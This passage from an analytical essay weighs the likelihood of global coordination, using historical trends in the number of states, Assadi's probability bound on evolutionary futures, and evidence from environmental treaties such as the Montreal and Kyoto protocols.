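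He estimates that the effective number by area was close to a million before the first large states formed, around 3000 BC, though he calls this figure extremely rough. The number fell in jumps as rulers learned to govern at a distance. Before about 650 BC it never went below 8,000. Persia then developed a system of provincial governors and relay stations for messages, and since then the number has never risen above 1,300. It reached its lowest point, 9, in 1925, when the British Empire was at its largest, and had risen to 24 by 1995.

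The long decline in the effective number of states fits the curve *N* = 1300*e*^(−0.0019*t*), where *t* is the year AD. On this curve the number halves about every 365 years and reaches one around 3800. But the actual numbers have differed from the curve by up to a factor of ten, and the curve takes about 1,200 years to fall by that much. So even if the trend continued, a single state could appear 1,200 years earlier or later than 3800.

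Taagepera also calculated the effective number of states from their shares of the world's population. He and the political scientist Miroslav Nemčok later published new estimates for both measures in *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, a chapter of their 2024 book.

| Effective number | Year it reaches one, 1997 estimate | Year it reaches one, 2024 estimate |
|---|---|---|
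| By area | 3800 | 3700 |
| By population | 4300 | 5000 |
| Combined | About 4000 | 4600 |

The 2024 combined date also takes account of the growth of the largest states. In another chapter, *How Top States Have Become Larger*, Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) extrapolate that growth alone and get a single state around the year 4400 based on area, or 5300 based on population. They conclude that a single state is highly unlikely much before 3000.

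The population-based date moved by 700 years between the two publications, so the data don't pin it down well. Taagepera warned in 1997 that "extrapolation is not prediction", and the 2024 chapter repeats the warning in almost the same words. Earlier forecasters were less careful. In 1967 Raoul Naroll gave even odds of a world state by 2200, partly because he assumed there would always be a state at least as large as the Soviet Union, which broke up less than 25 years later.

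There are better reasons for doubt than the wide error bars. Measured by population, the effective number fell from about a thousand to about 5 by AD 100, mostly because China was so populous. Since then it has shown no lasting decline, and so no trend towards a single state. It was about 5 again in the nineteenth century and had risen to 15 by 1995. Population is probably a better guide to an em economy than land area, because a government's land would matter less than the workers and computers on it.

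Taagepera points out that large states often grew by claiming land that hardly anyone lived on, such as steppe, desert and tundra. States have now divided up nearly all such land outside Antarctica. A state could set a new size record only by conquering other states or merging with them, so the trend toward larger states would have to continue without one of its main causes.

He also finds that large states have been short-lived. The typical one stayed above half its peak size for about 130 years, and this has not changed in 5,000 years. Better communications made empires larger but not longer-lasting. Unlike these states, a world state would have no foreign enemies, which might help it survive, but no historical evidence supports Bostrom's suggestion that it could be permanent.

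### Why the number of states rose again

The number of sovereign states fell from 125 in 1820 to 54 on the eve of the First World War, then rose to 76 by 1949 and to more than 190 today, according to VoxEU's *Changing political structures in the two waves of globalisation*.

The nineteenth-century figures depend on what counts as a state. They come from a dataset that Griffiths and Butcher built because an older list counted only states with diplomatic relations with Britain and France (*Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816--2011*, 2013). Our World in Data's *Sovereign state* (2023) gives their criteria as at least 10,000 people, control over much of the territory and recognition by other states. The first version of the dataset contained 363 states, and the second, which they describe in *States and their International Relations Since 1816* (2020), contains 482. If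 many of the additions existed in the early nineteenth century, the fall before 1914 was steeper than in the figures above, and today's total may not be a record. The rise since 1949 is much less doubtful.

Why did states merge during one period of growing trade and split during the next? Gancia, Ponzetto and Ventura (2016), in *Globalization and political structure*, explain both with one model. They imagine a world of many small localities, each of which wants slightly different public services, such as schools and welfare. A larger country can spread the fixed cost of government over more localities, and it has fewer borders to get in the way of trade. But its services suit each locality less well. If each country contains a share *S* of the world, the part of a locality's welfare that depends on *S* is

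*βγS* − *δS* − *φ*/*S*

Here *γ* is the gain from trade, *β* the share of industries in which borders block it, *δ* the cost of unsuitable services and *φ* the fixed cost of a government. Welfare is highest when

*S* = √(*φ* / (*δ* − *βγ*))

Cheaper transport raises *γ*, so the best size for a country goes up. Localities can also form an international union that regulates markets for everyone, while countries provide only the public services. Borders then no longer block trade, so the term *βγ* drops out and the best size for a country falls to √(*φ*/*δ*). But two levels of government are harder to coordinate than one.

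Suppose, for illustration, that *φ* is 0.01 and *δ* is 1. The world has ten countries of equal size when *βγ* is close to zero, and five when trade has raised *βγ* to 0.75. At that point, a union is worthwhile if its coordination cost is below 0.65 for each locality. If the localities form a union, the world returns to ten countries and trades more than before.

This fits the broad history fairly well. International trade grew from about 2 percent of world output in 1820 to 8 percent a century later, while the number of states fell. Between the wars, trade shrank and the number of states rose. After 1945, trade grew to more than 20 percent of output, but this time countries also built the World Trade Organization and the European Union, and the number of states kept rising.

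Gancia and his colleagues also consider a version of their model with conquest, in which powerful countries first build empires to gain access to markets, then find it cheaper to trade with free partners in a union. VoxEU reports that war decided more than a third of territorial disputes before 1950, and that diplomacy has settled almost 90 percent since. Nationalism, as Wendt describes it, could also have broken up the empires, and so could the rising cost of war. The economists reply that the cost of war alone can't explain why unions followed the empires. These causes are difficult to separate because there have been only two waves of globalisation to study.

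If their model is right, the number of states is a poor measure of coordination. In that model, the world ends up with many small countries in one union, which is more coordinated than a few large countries without one. The rise from 54 states to more than 190 would then not be evidence against Bostrom's view, which allows for a great deal of independence within a singleton.

But the model can't show that the world will coordinate, because it assumes much of what a forecaster needs to find out. In its basic version, localities bargain efficiently and reach the best available arrangement. They disagree only about public services and all want the same rules for markets. A limit on copying ems is a market rule that regions would disagree about. It would also reduce output, whereas the union in the model exists to increase trade.

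### From fewer states to one

Going from a million political units to 24 takes about fifteen halvings, and going from 24 to one takes fewer than five more. The remaining halvings may be harder than the earlier ones.

When there were thousands of small states, a conqueror could absorb many of them before the rest noticed or could respond. A state that tries to conquer the world today faces a few large rivals, all of which can see what it is doing. Chase-Dunn and Inoue (2010), in *Accelerating Global State Formation and Global Democracy*, observe that earlier systems of states periodically turned into empires covering their whole central region, but that the modern system has resisted this. Coalitions defeated both Napoleonic France and twentieth-century Germany when they tried. Chase-Dunn and Inoue attribute much of this resistance to capitalism. The leading powers, first the Dutch, then the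 British and then the Americans, became rich through trade, finance and, in the Dutch and British cases, distant colonies. They therefore had less use for tribute from conquered neighbours, and they organised the coalitions against states that wanted it.

The two sociologists still believe that the long-term trend is towards a global state. Each leading power has been larger relative to the whole system than the one before, and international organisations have become more important since the Napoleonic Wars. They add that a global state may take a very long time to form, and that no existing state is large enough to succeed the United States. The number of states could therefore fall to five, or to two, and stay there.

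Fewer states might make coordination easier even if the number never reached one. Larger states have more reason to hold back because more of the damage falls on them. In the earlier example, each of 200 regions would permit copying for any gain above 0.02. That threshold would rise to about 0.17 with 24 equal regions and to 2 with two. But the gain was 3, so even two states would both permit copying unless they made an agreement and kept it.

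The 5,000-year trend may also be too slow. If ems arrive within the next few centuries, it gives almost no reason to expect a single state in time to regulate them. The trend is more relevant to colonization, but Hanson's deadline would probably pass well before 4600, and if a world state formed only then, the colonists might already have left.

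## The case for having no default

A forecaster doesn't have to start by assuming that the world will coordinate or that it will fail to. Assadi suggests listing the ways in which something could restrain competition and putting a probability on each. He arranges them as questions in a flowchart. Will there be a world government? If not, will independent actors coordinate strongly enough without one? If they don't, will defence be so much easier than attack that they don't need to? If the answer to all three is no, he expects an evolutionary future.

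### World government, or coordination without one

The first possibility is a world government, which could ban a profitable practice everywhere. Assadi thinks one might form through conquest or voluntarily, as states gradually give up power. He warns forecasters against considering only today's institutions. Someone in AD 600 asking whether one state would ever rule the whole Middle East and North Africa would probably have thought about the Persian and Byzantine empires, and so missed the rise of Islam.

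Wealth alone may not make conquest possible. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery within range of Seoul protect it. Conversely, if only one power could block nuclear missiles, it might conquer the world without getting any richer.

The line between a world government and strong coordination isn't sharp. Assadi can't tell whether the United States was one state or many from 1781 to 1789, when the states formed a loose confederation. A worldwide confederation would raise the same question, but the label wouldn't affect a forecaster's final figure as long as the forecaster counted the confederation exactly once.

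Strong coordination could come from better bargaining, which technology might help with, or from people wanting more similar things. In the copying example, a region that cared about every other region as much as itself would count the whole loss, not just its own share, and would permit copying only if it made the world better off.

In *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Assadi suggests that many political disagreements are really about facts, such as how taxes affect employment. Better social science might then reduce them. But facts would do less to settle a dispute over copying, because the low wages that hurt workers would benefit employers. He is also sceptical that people will converge on one morality.

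### How defence could make coordination unnecessary

Assadi's main historical example of unchosen change is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from a given area of land than hunter-gatherers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming themselves. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease, so he doubts that most people would have chosen this. (Nobody at the time left a record of what they wanted, as he admits in the interview.)

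Some hunter-gatherers escaped because they lived on remote islands. He suggests the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean as an example. Farmers couldn't reach the most isolated islanders until navigation improved, so those islanders kept their way of life without an agreement with the farmers or relying on them to hold back.

A strong defensive advantage would put everyone in a similar position. In the earlier table, a region that limited copying did badly if its neighbour permitted copying. Suppose instead that nobody can threaten either region, and that limiting copying is worth 3 to each region and permitting it is worth 2, whatever the other region does. Each region then limits copying for its own benefit, and they have nothing to negotiate. Hear This Idea has a similar example, in which five states can't attack each other and can therefore mostly ignore what the others do.

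The protection can also come from deterrence. If every state had a bomb that could destroy the world, each might leave the others alone. Lukas Finnveden, a researcher who commented on the paper, pointed out that it is odd to call such a bomb defensive. But the argument depends on whether people can keep what they have without having to use it in a particular way.

Defenders would need an enormous advantage to stay safe if economies were still growing at different rates. Suppose that taking territory costs a hundred times as much as holding it, and that two regions with equal output spend the same share of it on their forces. If one region doubles its output every month while the other's stays flat, it can afford to conquer the other after less than seven months. Even a millionfold advantage would last only about twenty months. Lasting safety would need either a barrier that no amount of spending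 could overcome or an end to such unequal growth. The sea was such a barrier for the islanders until ships improved.

Space might provide better barriers. A defender might see attackers coming from far away, but a small, fast projectile could arrive from any direction and badly damage a planet. Assadi told Hear This Idea that he had no strong view on whether space favours attackers or defenders. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from each other completely, but that is too late to matter for most forecasts.

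Even perfect defence protects only what someone already holds. If whoever reached a star first could keep it forever, the people keenest to grab stars might still end up with most of them. This happens at Hanson's frontier, even though defenders there have the advantage. Carl Shulman replies that colonists with other values could grab just as much at first and pursue those values once they were safe. They would need to keep the same goals throughout the race, and Assadi notes that they might have to give up consumption now for benefits far in the future.

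### A lower bound on the probability

If an evolutionary future is inevitable whenever all these restraints fail, it is at least as likely as their joint failure. Assadi therefore multiplies three probabilities:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong multilateral coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of these)

A forecaster who assigns 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6 gets a combined probability of about 29 percent, while one who assigns 0.2 each time gets 0.8 percent. To dismiss the possibility, the second forecaster must be 80 percent confident in a world government, 80 percent confident in strong coordination if no world government forms, and 80 percent confident in strong defence if neither happens.

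The conditions in the formula are easy to overlook. The distrust that prevented a world government might also prevent a treaty, so a forecaster who starts with 0.2 might reasonably raise the next two figures to 0.5. This raises the bound to 0.05, about six times its previous value. But a world government might also fail to form because conquest was too difficult, which would be a reason to expect strong defence.

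The bound also leaves out cases in which a restraint exists but doesn't work. If *L* is the lower bound and *f* is the chance that competition prevails when at least one restraint exists, the total probability is *L* + (1 − *L*)*f*. The table uses an invented value of 0.3 for *f*.

| Chances that each restraint is missing | Lower bound | Total if *f* is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.31 |
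| 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| 0.98, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

Even the forecaster in the top row can dismiss an evolutionary future only if they are also confident that the restraints would work. Someone who expects ems within a century might fit the bottom row. They could think a world government quite likely by the year 5000 but give it only a 2 percent chance of forming in time.

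Assadi told Hear This Idea that his lower bound was about one in ten. The interviewer had expected a higher number and could imagine treating an evolutionary future as the default. Assadi replied that people who see it that way probably expect a world government to "just mess up", a view he finds plausible but hard to evaluate.

Only the first two probabilities bear on whether the world will coordinate, because a lack of defensive advantage is not itself a failure to coordinate. The forecaster with 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6 therefore gives a 49 percent chance that the world will fail to coordinate. The forecaster still needs a basis for those two figures, and Assadi recommends no particular numbers. No state has ever ruled the world, but states have grown much larger over 5,000 years, and a forecaster who treats one of these facts as the natural starting point has reintroduced a default.

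### Does competition always win if every restraint fails?

Assadi writes in the paper that it is difficult to see how else humanity could prevent an evolutionary future. In the interview, he goes further and says there would be no way to prevent one.

The present seems to be a counterexample. There is no world government and large countries can threaten each other, yet many costly practices survive. For instance, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Assadi attributes this to technology now changing too quickly for selection to keep up. By the time competition has begun to favor the practices that suit one level of technology, another has arrived. If technological change eventually slows, selection will have more time to work.

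This explanation is reasonable, but it supports the premise much more strongly for a million-year frontier than for a brief em era. Em wages could still fall quickly, because that doesn't depend on the slow selection of institutions.

*We're not on track to explore the whole design space* (2026) argues that past choices and the cost of computing will probably limit AI developers to a tiny fraction of possible designs. Competition might therefore never include the most ruthless design. But selection among the designs that do exist could still lead to an outcome almost no one would have chosen, just as farming spread without anyone trying every possible way of life. This makes the argument better evidence against the most extreme outcomes than against evolutionary futures in general.

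People might also escape a competitive period later. Assadi told Hear This Idea that anyone who multiplies the probabilities should stipulate that the evolutionary future is irreversible. It might be irreversible because people's preferences could adapt until they no longer wanted to go back, or because no great changes in production remained to upset the established order. If a forecaster thinks that the failure of every restraint would lead to a permanent evolutionary future with probability 0.8, the bound of 0.29 falls to about 0.24.

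Humanity might not last long enough for any of this to happen, so in a footnote Assadi multiplies the result by one minus the probability that humans go extinct or uncontrolled AIs seize power first. If that probability is 10 percent, 0.29 becomes about 0.26. The lower figure is no reason to expect more coordination, because a nuclear war that killed everyone would be a failure to coordinate, yet it would reduce the probability of an evolutionary future as Assadi defines it.

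### Escapes from subsistence

A bound of this kind depends on which restraints are listed. A fourth restraint with a 0.7 chance of failing when the others did would lower the bound from 0.29 to 0.21. Wei Dai's *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the same problem for Hanson's prediction that most people will eventually live close to subsistence. Dai, a computer scientist, lists six alternatives and advises forecasters to ask repeatedly whether every alternative they can think of is really improbable, and whether they have missed any.

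| Scenario | What keeps incomes above subsistence |
|---|---|
| Singleton | A world government or superpower limits population everywhere |
| Strong security | Communities limit their own populations and keep out invaders and immigrants |
| Non-human capital | Countries with too many people and too few machines lose power, so they either limit births or fall to stronger rivals |
| Unlimited growth | Economic growth turns out to have no physical limit |
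| Selfish memes | Ideas spread by diverting people's resources away from having children |
| Disasters and outside forces | Disease, war, natural disasters, aliens or the keeper of a simulation we live in holds the population down |

Only the singleton scenario requires a worldwide authority. In the non-human capital scenario, competition between countries keeps people rich, so a forecaster who correctly predicts that the world won't coordinate could still be wrong about wages. But most of these scenarios don't lower Assadi's bound, because people could be well off in a world that nobody chose.

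Dai still sees a need for coordination. In a later comment about AI safety, Dai writes that people will have to bypass or override markets somehow, for example through international agreements and government bans.

In the non-human capital scenario, Dai suggests that a heavily mechanised country could make plenty of consumer goods in peacetime. The scenario has a gap, since a country that spent its surplus on weapons could gain an edge over one that let its citizens enjoy it. Hanson replied that Dai needed to learn more growth theory, which doesn't explain what is wrong with Dai's argument.

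Readers proposed other escapes, such as entertainment so absorbing that most people don't bother to have children. One commenter objected that "most people" isn't enough, because groups that still wanted large families, such as the Amish, would keep growing. Another pointed out that members might leave faster than the group could replace them. If each couple has six children and half of them stay, the group grows by 50 percent in a generation, but if only 30 percent stay, it shrinks by 10 percent. Departures would do less to limit growth among ems, because a new copy starts with the same wishes as the original and is likely to be just as keen on copying.

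In the comments on *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, Hanson said that he was giving his best estimates, that he was not 99.9 percent confident in them, and that they were mostly about median income. That is a fair defence of making the forecast, but a best estimate can be more likely than any single alternative and still less likely than all of them together. Dai said he was more interested in the full distribution of outcomes.

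Hanson also argued that strong security might keep the median high in countries that limited their populations, but not globally. Dai agreed that strong security wouldn't be enough alone, but said it would work if a large majority of countries also adopted limits, whereas without it every country would have to agree to them.

Dai then asked why Hanson had chosen the median rather than the average. "Theory makes clearer predictions about medians than means," Hanson replied. Dai thought this looked like a bias, because people who care about average income should discuss it even if it is harder to predict. He also thought Hanson's prediction of doom for nature depended on the average. If one person had half of the world's income and everyone else lived at subsistence, that person alone could preserve much of nature.

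Dai is right that the median doesn't reveal this person, but the average barely does either. If a million people each have an income of 1 and one person has a million, the median is 1 and the average is only about 2. To predict what would happen to nature, a forecaster would need to know who held the surplus and what they wanted to do with it.

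## What environmental treaties show about worldwide agreement

Anyone who uses Assadi's method has to estimate how likely states are to coordinate strongly without a world government. Treaties are the obvious evidence. Governments have made more than 250,000 of them, and researchers have tried to measure what a few of these treaties achieved.

Steven Hoffman, a professor of global health, law and political science at York University in Canada, led the broadest review of this research, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022). He describes it in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Over ten years, his team went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects in numbers. His co-author Mathieu Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only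 about 82 of these had enough detail for a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies statistically. The team analysed 53 treaties.

A study of sulphur pollution and a study of child labour use different units. To compare them, the team converted each result to a Z-statistic, as Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, explain:

*Z* = estimated effect / standard error

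The standard error measures how much the estimate would vary by chance. If a treaty did nothing, *Z* would fall between about −2 and 2 in 95 percent of studies. The team combined the results for each policy area and checked whether the average clearly differed from zero.

The team found measurable benefits only from treaties on trade and finance. It found none from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security, and some of these may have done harm. For example, studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to increases in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that little will happen if they break them.

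Treaties that came out of small forums also tended to do better, possibly because negotiators who need a consensus weaken the text a little for each government that objects. Poirier mentions forums of fewer than five countries, which is discouraging for a worldwide limit that nearly 200 would have to accept.

Outside trade and finance, enforcement, defined as penalties such as fines or expulsion, was the only design choice that seemed to help. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. But according to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, only two of the five environmental treaties had enforcement mechanisms, and none of the 28 on human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security did. The comparison is therefore between two treaties and 31 others, and anything else unusual about those two could explain the result. Trade treaties worked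 with or without enforcement, so it isn't always necessary either.

The success of trade treaties is weaker evidence for global coordination than it looks. *Does the WTO Promote Trade?* combines 2,547 estimates from 71 papers and finds that the World Trade Organization increases trade on average. Governments do restrain themselves to achieve this, by giving up tariffs that some of their own industries want. But in doing so they give up the power to shield firms from foreign competitors. In the copying example, a successful trade treaty would help the permissive region sell em labour to everyone else.

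### Why a weak average can hide a large success

A Z-statistic combines the size of an effect with the precision of the estimate. If a treaty cuts pollution by 1 percent and the standard error is 0.25 points, *Z* is 4. If another cuts it by 50 percent but the standard error is 50 points, *Z* is only 1. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* (Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues, 2016), the plan for the review, had called for dividing the difference in average outcomes by the standard deviation instead, which would have measured more directly how much each treaty changed outcomes.

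A second problem is that averaging can hide a single large success. Suppose that nine treaties do nothing and a tenth eliminates 98 percent of a pollutant. The average effect is 9.8 percent and its standard error is also 9.8 points, so *Z* is 1 and the average effect is not statistically significant. *Z* would be 1 however large the single success was. Yet the tenth treaty is important evidence for a forecaster who wants to know whether the world can ever coordinate.

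A treaty that every country joins may also be hard to study, because researchers usually compare countries that joined with countries that didn't. This method therefore works worst for the agreements that come closest to global coordination.

Even when some countries stay out of a treaty, they may differ from members in ways that distort the comparison. Countries that were going to cut pollution anyway may be the first to join, which would make the treaty look more effective than it is. Hoffman and colleagues expected to find no randomised trials, because nobody can assign treaties to countries by lot. The political scientist Beth Simmons notes that ratification is not random and that the statistical methods for dealing with this are "highly imperfect".

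Studies can also underestimate a treaty's effect. *Before ratification* argues that states sometimes change their policies early to encourage a partner to ratify, so studies that measure only from ratification miss those changes. That would fit the finding by Hoffman's team that effects were largest just after signing, much smaller after ratification and absent once a treaty took legal force. The team itself thinks the pattern arises because the attention and social pressure around negotiations matter more than the law that follows. Which explanation is right matters for a long-lasting limit, because social pressure can fade while a changed policy may stay in place.

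Estimates of a treaty's effect can depend heavily on the method used, as studies of three European protocols on air pollution show. The 1985 Helsinki protocol covered sulphur dioxide, the 1988 Sofia protocol nitrogen oxides and the 1991 Geneva protocol volatile organic compounds. Isaksen (2018) cites several studies that found no effect from the Helsinki protocol and only small reductions from the Sofia protocol, but her own analysis found that the protocols led to sizeable cuts in emissions. A review that included different studies of the same few treaties could have reached a more favourable conclusion about environmental treaties.

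### Why the Montreal Protocol worked better than Kyoto or Paris

The 1987 Montreal Protocol is the best candidate for the tenth treaty. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which protects the Earth from ultraviolet light. Every UN member state eventually joined the protocol. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015 were meant to limit greenhouse gases, but have been much less successful.

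A few chemical companies made the world's CFCs, and one of them, DuPont, made about a quarter of the supply. Governments could therefore regulate the factories without having to regulate hundreds of millions of refrigerator owners. Carbon dioxide comes from power stations, cars, furnaces and ships in every country. Governments could in principle regulate the companies that extract fossil fuels, but some states depend on those companies for most of their income.

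CFCs also turned out to be cheap to replace, and companies such as DuPont could expect to sell the substitutes. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites official American estimates from the time that complying would cost the United States about $21 billion. The benefits, mostly fewer deaths from skin cancer over many decades, would be about $3.6 trillion if other countries complied and about $1.4 trillion even if none did.

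The United States therefore had good reason to cut CFCs alone. In the earlier formula, its own share of the loss, *c*/*n*, was much greater than its gain from continuing, *b*. Region A in the table, by contrast, did better by permitting copying whatever B did. Sunstein cites an estimate that Kyoto would have cost the United States $325 billion and brought it $12 billion in benefits. Economists have since raised their estimates of climate damage a great deal, but most of that damage would still fall on other countries.

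Some governments had less to gain from saving the ozone layer, and trade restrictions gave them another reason to join. The Montreal Protocol banned its members from buying CFCs from non-members and later from selling to them. It also restricted trade in products that contained CFCs. Suppose that giving up CFCs costs a country *k*, that losing all its trade in these goods would cost it *t*, and that members make up a share *m* of the market. The country does better by joining when

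*m* > *k*/*t*

If *k* is 2 and *t* is 5, it joins once members make up more than 40 percent of the market. Each new member raises *m* and gives the remaining countries more reason to follow. Ratification can spread even without a trade ban. Researchers at Ohio State University's Mershon Center found that one country's ratification of an environmental treaty encouraged others to join much more often than it tempted them to free-ride.

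The same threshold makes a trade ban less reliable against the region that permits copying, because the region's growth reduces everyone else's share of the world economy. If the region starts with 1 percent of world output and doubles its output every month, the countries that limit copying fall below a 40 percent share after a little more than seven months. From then on, with these invented costs, a country would do better to leave the agreement and trade with the region, so a ban would have to work before then.

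Neither Kyoto nor Paris restricts trade with countries that haven't joined. The European Union has begun to charge importers of some goods for the carbon emitted in making them, but it acted on its own authority, and many developing countries object.

Poorer countries also got a better deal on ozone than on climate. They had an extra ten years to phase out CFCs, and from the early 1990s a fund paid the agreed extra cost of switching. It has spent more than $4 billion. China and India, which had stayed out of the ozone treaty at first, joined soon after governments agreed to create the fund. Under the UN climate agreements, rich countries promised poorer ones $100 billion a year by 2020 and reached that level two years late. This is far more than the ozone fund spent, but it covers a much smaller share of the cost of what the recipients would have to do.

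The Montreal Protocol eliminated about 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances. Scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to return to its 1980 condition around 2066. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, so the phase-out slowed global warming too (Zaelke, 2026, *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World Twice*).

Some producers cheated. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese government acted against illegal producers. The scientists could detect the cheating because the gas spreads through the atmosphere to monitoring stations thousands of miles away, whereas an unlicensed em would release nothing comparable.

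The Kyoto Protocol required 37 industrialised countries and the European Union to cut their combined emissions by about 5 percent from 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016) found that all 36 countries that took part met their targets, nine of them only by buying credits from abroad. From 1990 to 2012, the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than 50 percent, mostly in countries without targets.

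The treaty may even have caused some of that increase. In *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (2012), the economists Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated that Kyoto reduced emissions inside participating countries by about 7 percent but did not reduce the emissions caused by what their residents consumed. Those countries imported more carbon-intensive goods instead. Limits on ems could fail in the same way if employers hired ems in another country over a network, which would be easier than shipping steel.

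Under the Paris Agreement, nearly every country sets its own target and has no legal duty to meet it. Countries do have a duty to submit new targets, but about 95 percent missed the February 2025 deadline. Projected warming has fallen since 2015, partly because solar panels and batteries have become much cheaper. If clean energy becomes the cheapest option everywhere, emissions could fall sharply without any country giving up a profitable activity.

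### How whaling declined

Restraint in whaling came late, and whalers killed nearly three million whales in the twentieth century. The main whaling countries founded the International Whaling Commission in 1946 to keep the industry going by limiting the catch. At first the commission set one Antarctic quota for all fleets and stopped the season when they reached it, so each country bought more and faster ships to take a larger share before the season ended. The quotas were also too high, and Soviet fleets killed about 180,000 whales that they did not report.

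The International Whaling Commission voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982, and it took effect a few years later. By then the annual catch had already fallen by more than two-thirds from its peak in the 1960s, because whales had become scarce. Britain and the Netherlands had left the industry, and cheaper products had replaced whale oil in margarine and soap.

A government that objected to the moratorium in time does not have to follow it. Norway objected and still hunts whales. Iceland left the commission and rejoined with a reservation that allows it to hunt, and Japan left in 2019. Together the three countries now kill about a thousand whales a year or fewer, compared with more than 60,000 a year worldwide in the early 1960s. The moratorium probably contributed to the decline, as did American pressure, including threats to restrict fish imports from countries that ignored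 the commission. Several whale populations have recovered. But countries limited whaling only after most of the profit had gone, and an em economy that doubles every month would leave no comparable time to learn from a collapse.

### Do states keep treaties because they ask for little?

Compliance with Kyoto was perfect, but global emissions still rose. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom had already explained how this could happen in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States can easily comply with a shallow treaty, but a deep one needs stronger punishment because each state has more to gain by cheating.

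The earlier payoff table can illustrate this. Suppose that two regions face the same choice every year, and that if either cheats, both permit copying from then on. A region that keeps to the limit gets 3 a year. If it cheats, it gets 4 once and then 2 a year. Let *δ* be how much it values next year's payoff compared with this year's. If *T* is the payoff from cheating once, the region keeps to the limit when

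*δ* ≥ (*T* − 3) / (*T* − 2)

With *T* equal to 4, *δ* must be at least 0.5. If a stricter limit raised *T* to 6 and changed nothing else, *δ* would have to be at least 0.75. Both thresholds also depend on the other region still being able to retaliate next year, which may not be true if the region that cheated has outgrown it.

Downs and his colleagues were responding to what political scientists call the managerial view, which Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes set out in *On Compliance* (1993). They argue that states mostly sign treaties they intend to keep, and that violations usually happen because the text is ambiguous, the state lacks the money or officials to carry it out, or change takes longer than negotiators expected. They think punishing such a state would do little good, and that it needs clearer rules, regular reporting and practical help instead.

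Russia's experience with the Montreal Protocol supports both sides. In 1995 Russia admitted that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production. The other members responded much as Chayes and Chayes would advise, by arranging international funding to help Russia close its CFC factories. But they also attached conditions to the help and restricted Russia's CFC exports. Production ended about five years late. It is hard to say whether the help would have worked without the restrictions.

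I find it difficult to classify the treaty as simply deep or shallow.

The Montreal Protocol was shallow for the United States by Downs and his colleagues' definition, because the country would have gained from cutting CFCs on its own. It was much deeper for India, which had less to gain and a growing market for refrigerators. India joined when the treaty offered both payments and continued trade, which fits their prediction that deep agreements need strong incentives.

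Domestic politics may also keep treaties shallow. According to Newswise, the economist Marco Battaglini and a colleague argue that politicians sign weak environmental treaties because doing so helps them win re-election. The Newswise article gives Kyoto and Paris as examples of agreements without penalties. Negotiators later added a penalty to Kyoto that required a country that missed its target to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30 percent of it. But a country could avoid this by leaving, as Canada did. In 1999, the US government's audit office, GAO, found that experts agreed that environmental treaties needed better enforcement but disagreed on how to provide it.

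### Where negotiations stood in December 2026

Climate diplomacy had two setbacks in 2026. The United States left the Paris Agreement in January, a year after giving notice. In November, the annual UN climate conference in Antalya failed to agree on its main political statement, as Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for the advocacy group Third World Network, blame the European Union, which threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels. Countries did agree on 36 agenda items, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. These included climate finance and help in adapting to a warmer climate, but no new limit on fossil fuels.

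Shipping produces about 3 percent of greenhouse gas emissions and should be easier to regulate than most industries, because ports can inspect any visiting ship, whatever flag it flies. In April 2025 the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, approved draft rules combining a fuel standard with a price on emissions. A group led by the United States and Saudi Arabia blocked their adoption later that year, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026).

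On 4 December 2026 the members put off adoption for a second time, although most backed the core design (World Resources Institute, *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs*, 2026). They agreed instead on a weaker outline to negotiate in April. Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, reports that the new rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than first planned. The agency's head said he had not forced a vote because a divided membership would make the rules harder to carry out. So a few powerful states can delay a limit that most others want, even where enforcement is practical.

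Governments began work on a plastics treaty in 2022 and gave themselves two years, but they still had no agreement in late 2026. They disagree most about whether to limit production, according to KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*. Talks resume in Nairobi in March 2027, and CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026) reports that the chair is hopeful. A treaty that dealt only with waste would be easier to agree on, but it would not limit production, which is the profitable activity.

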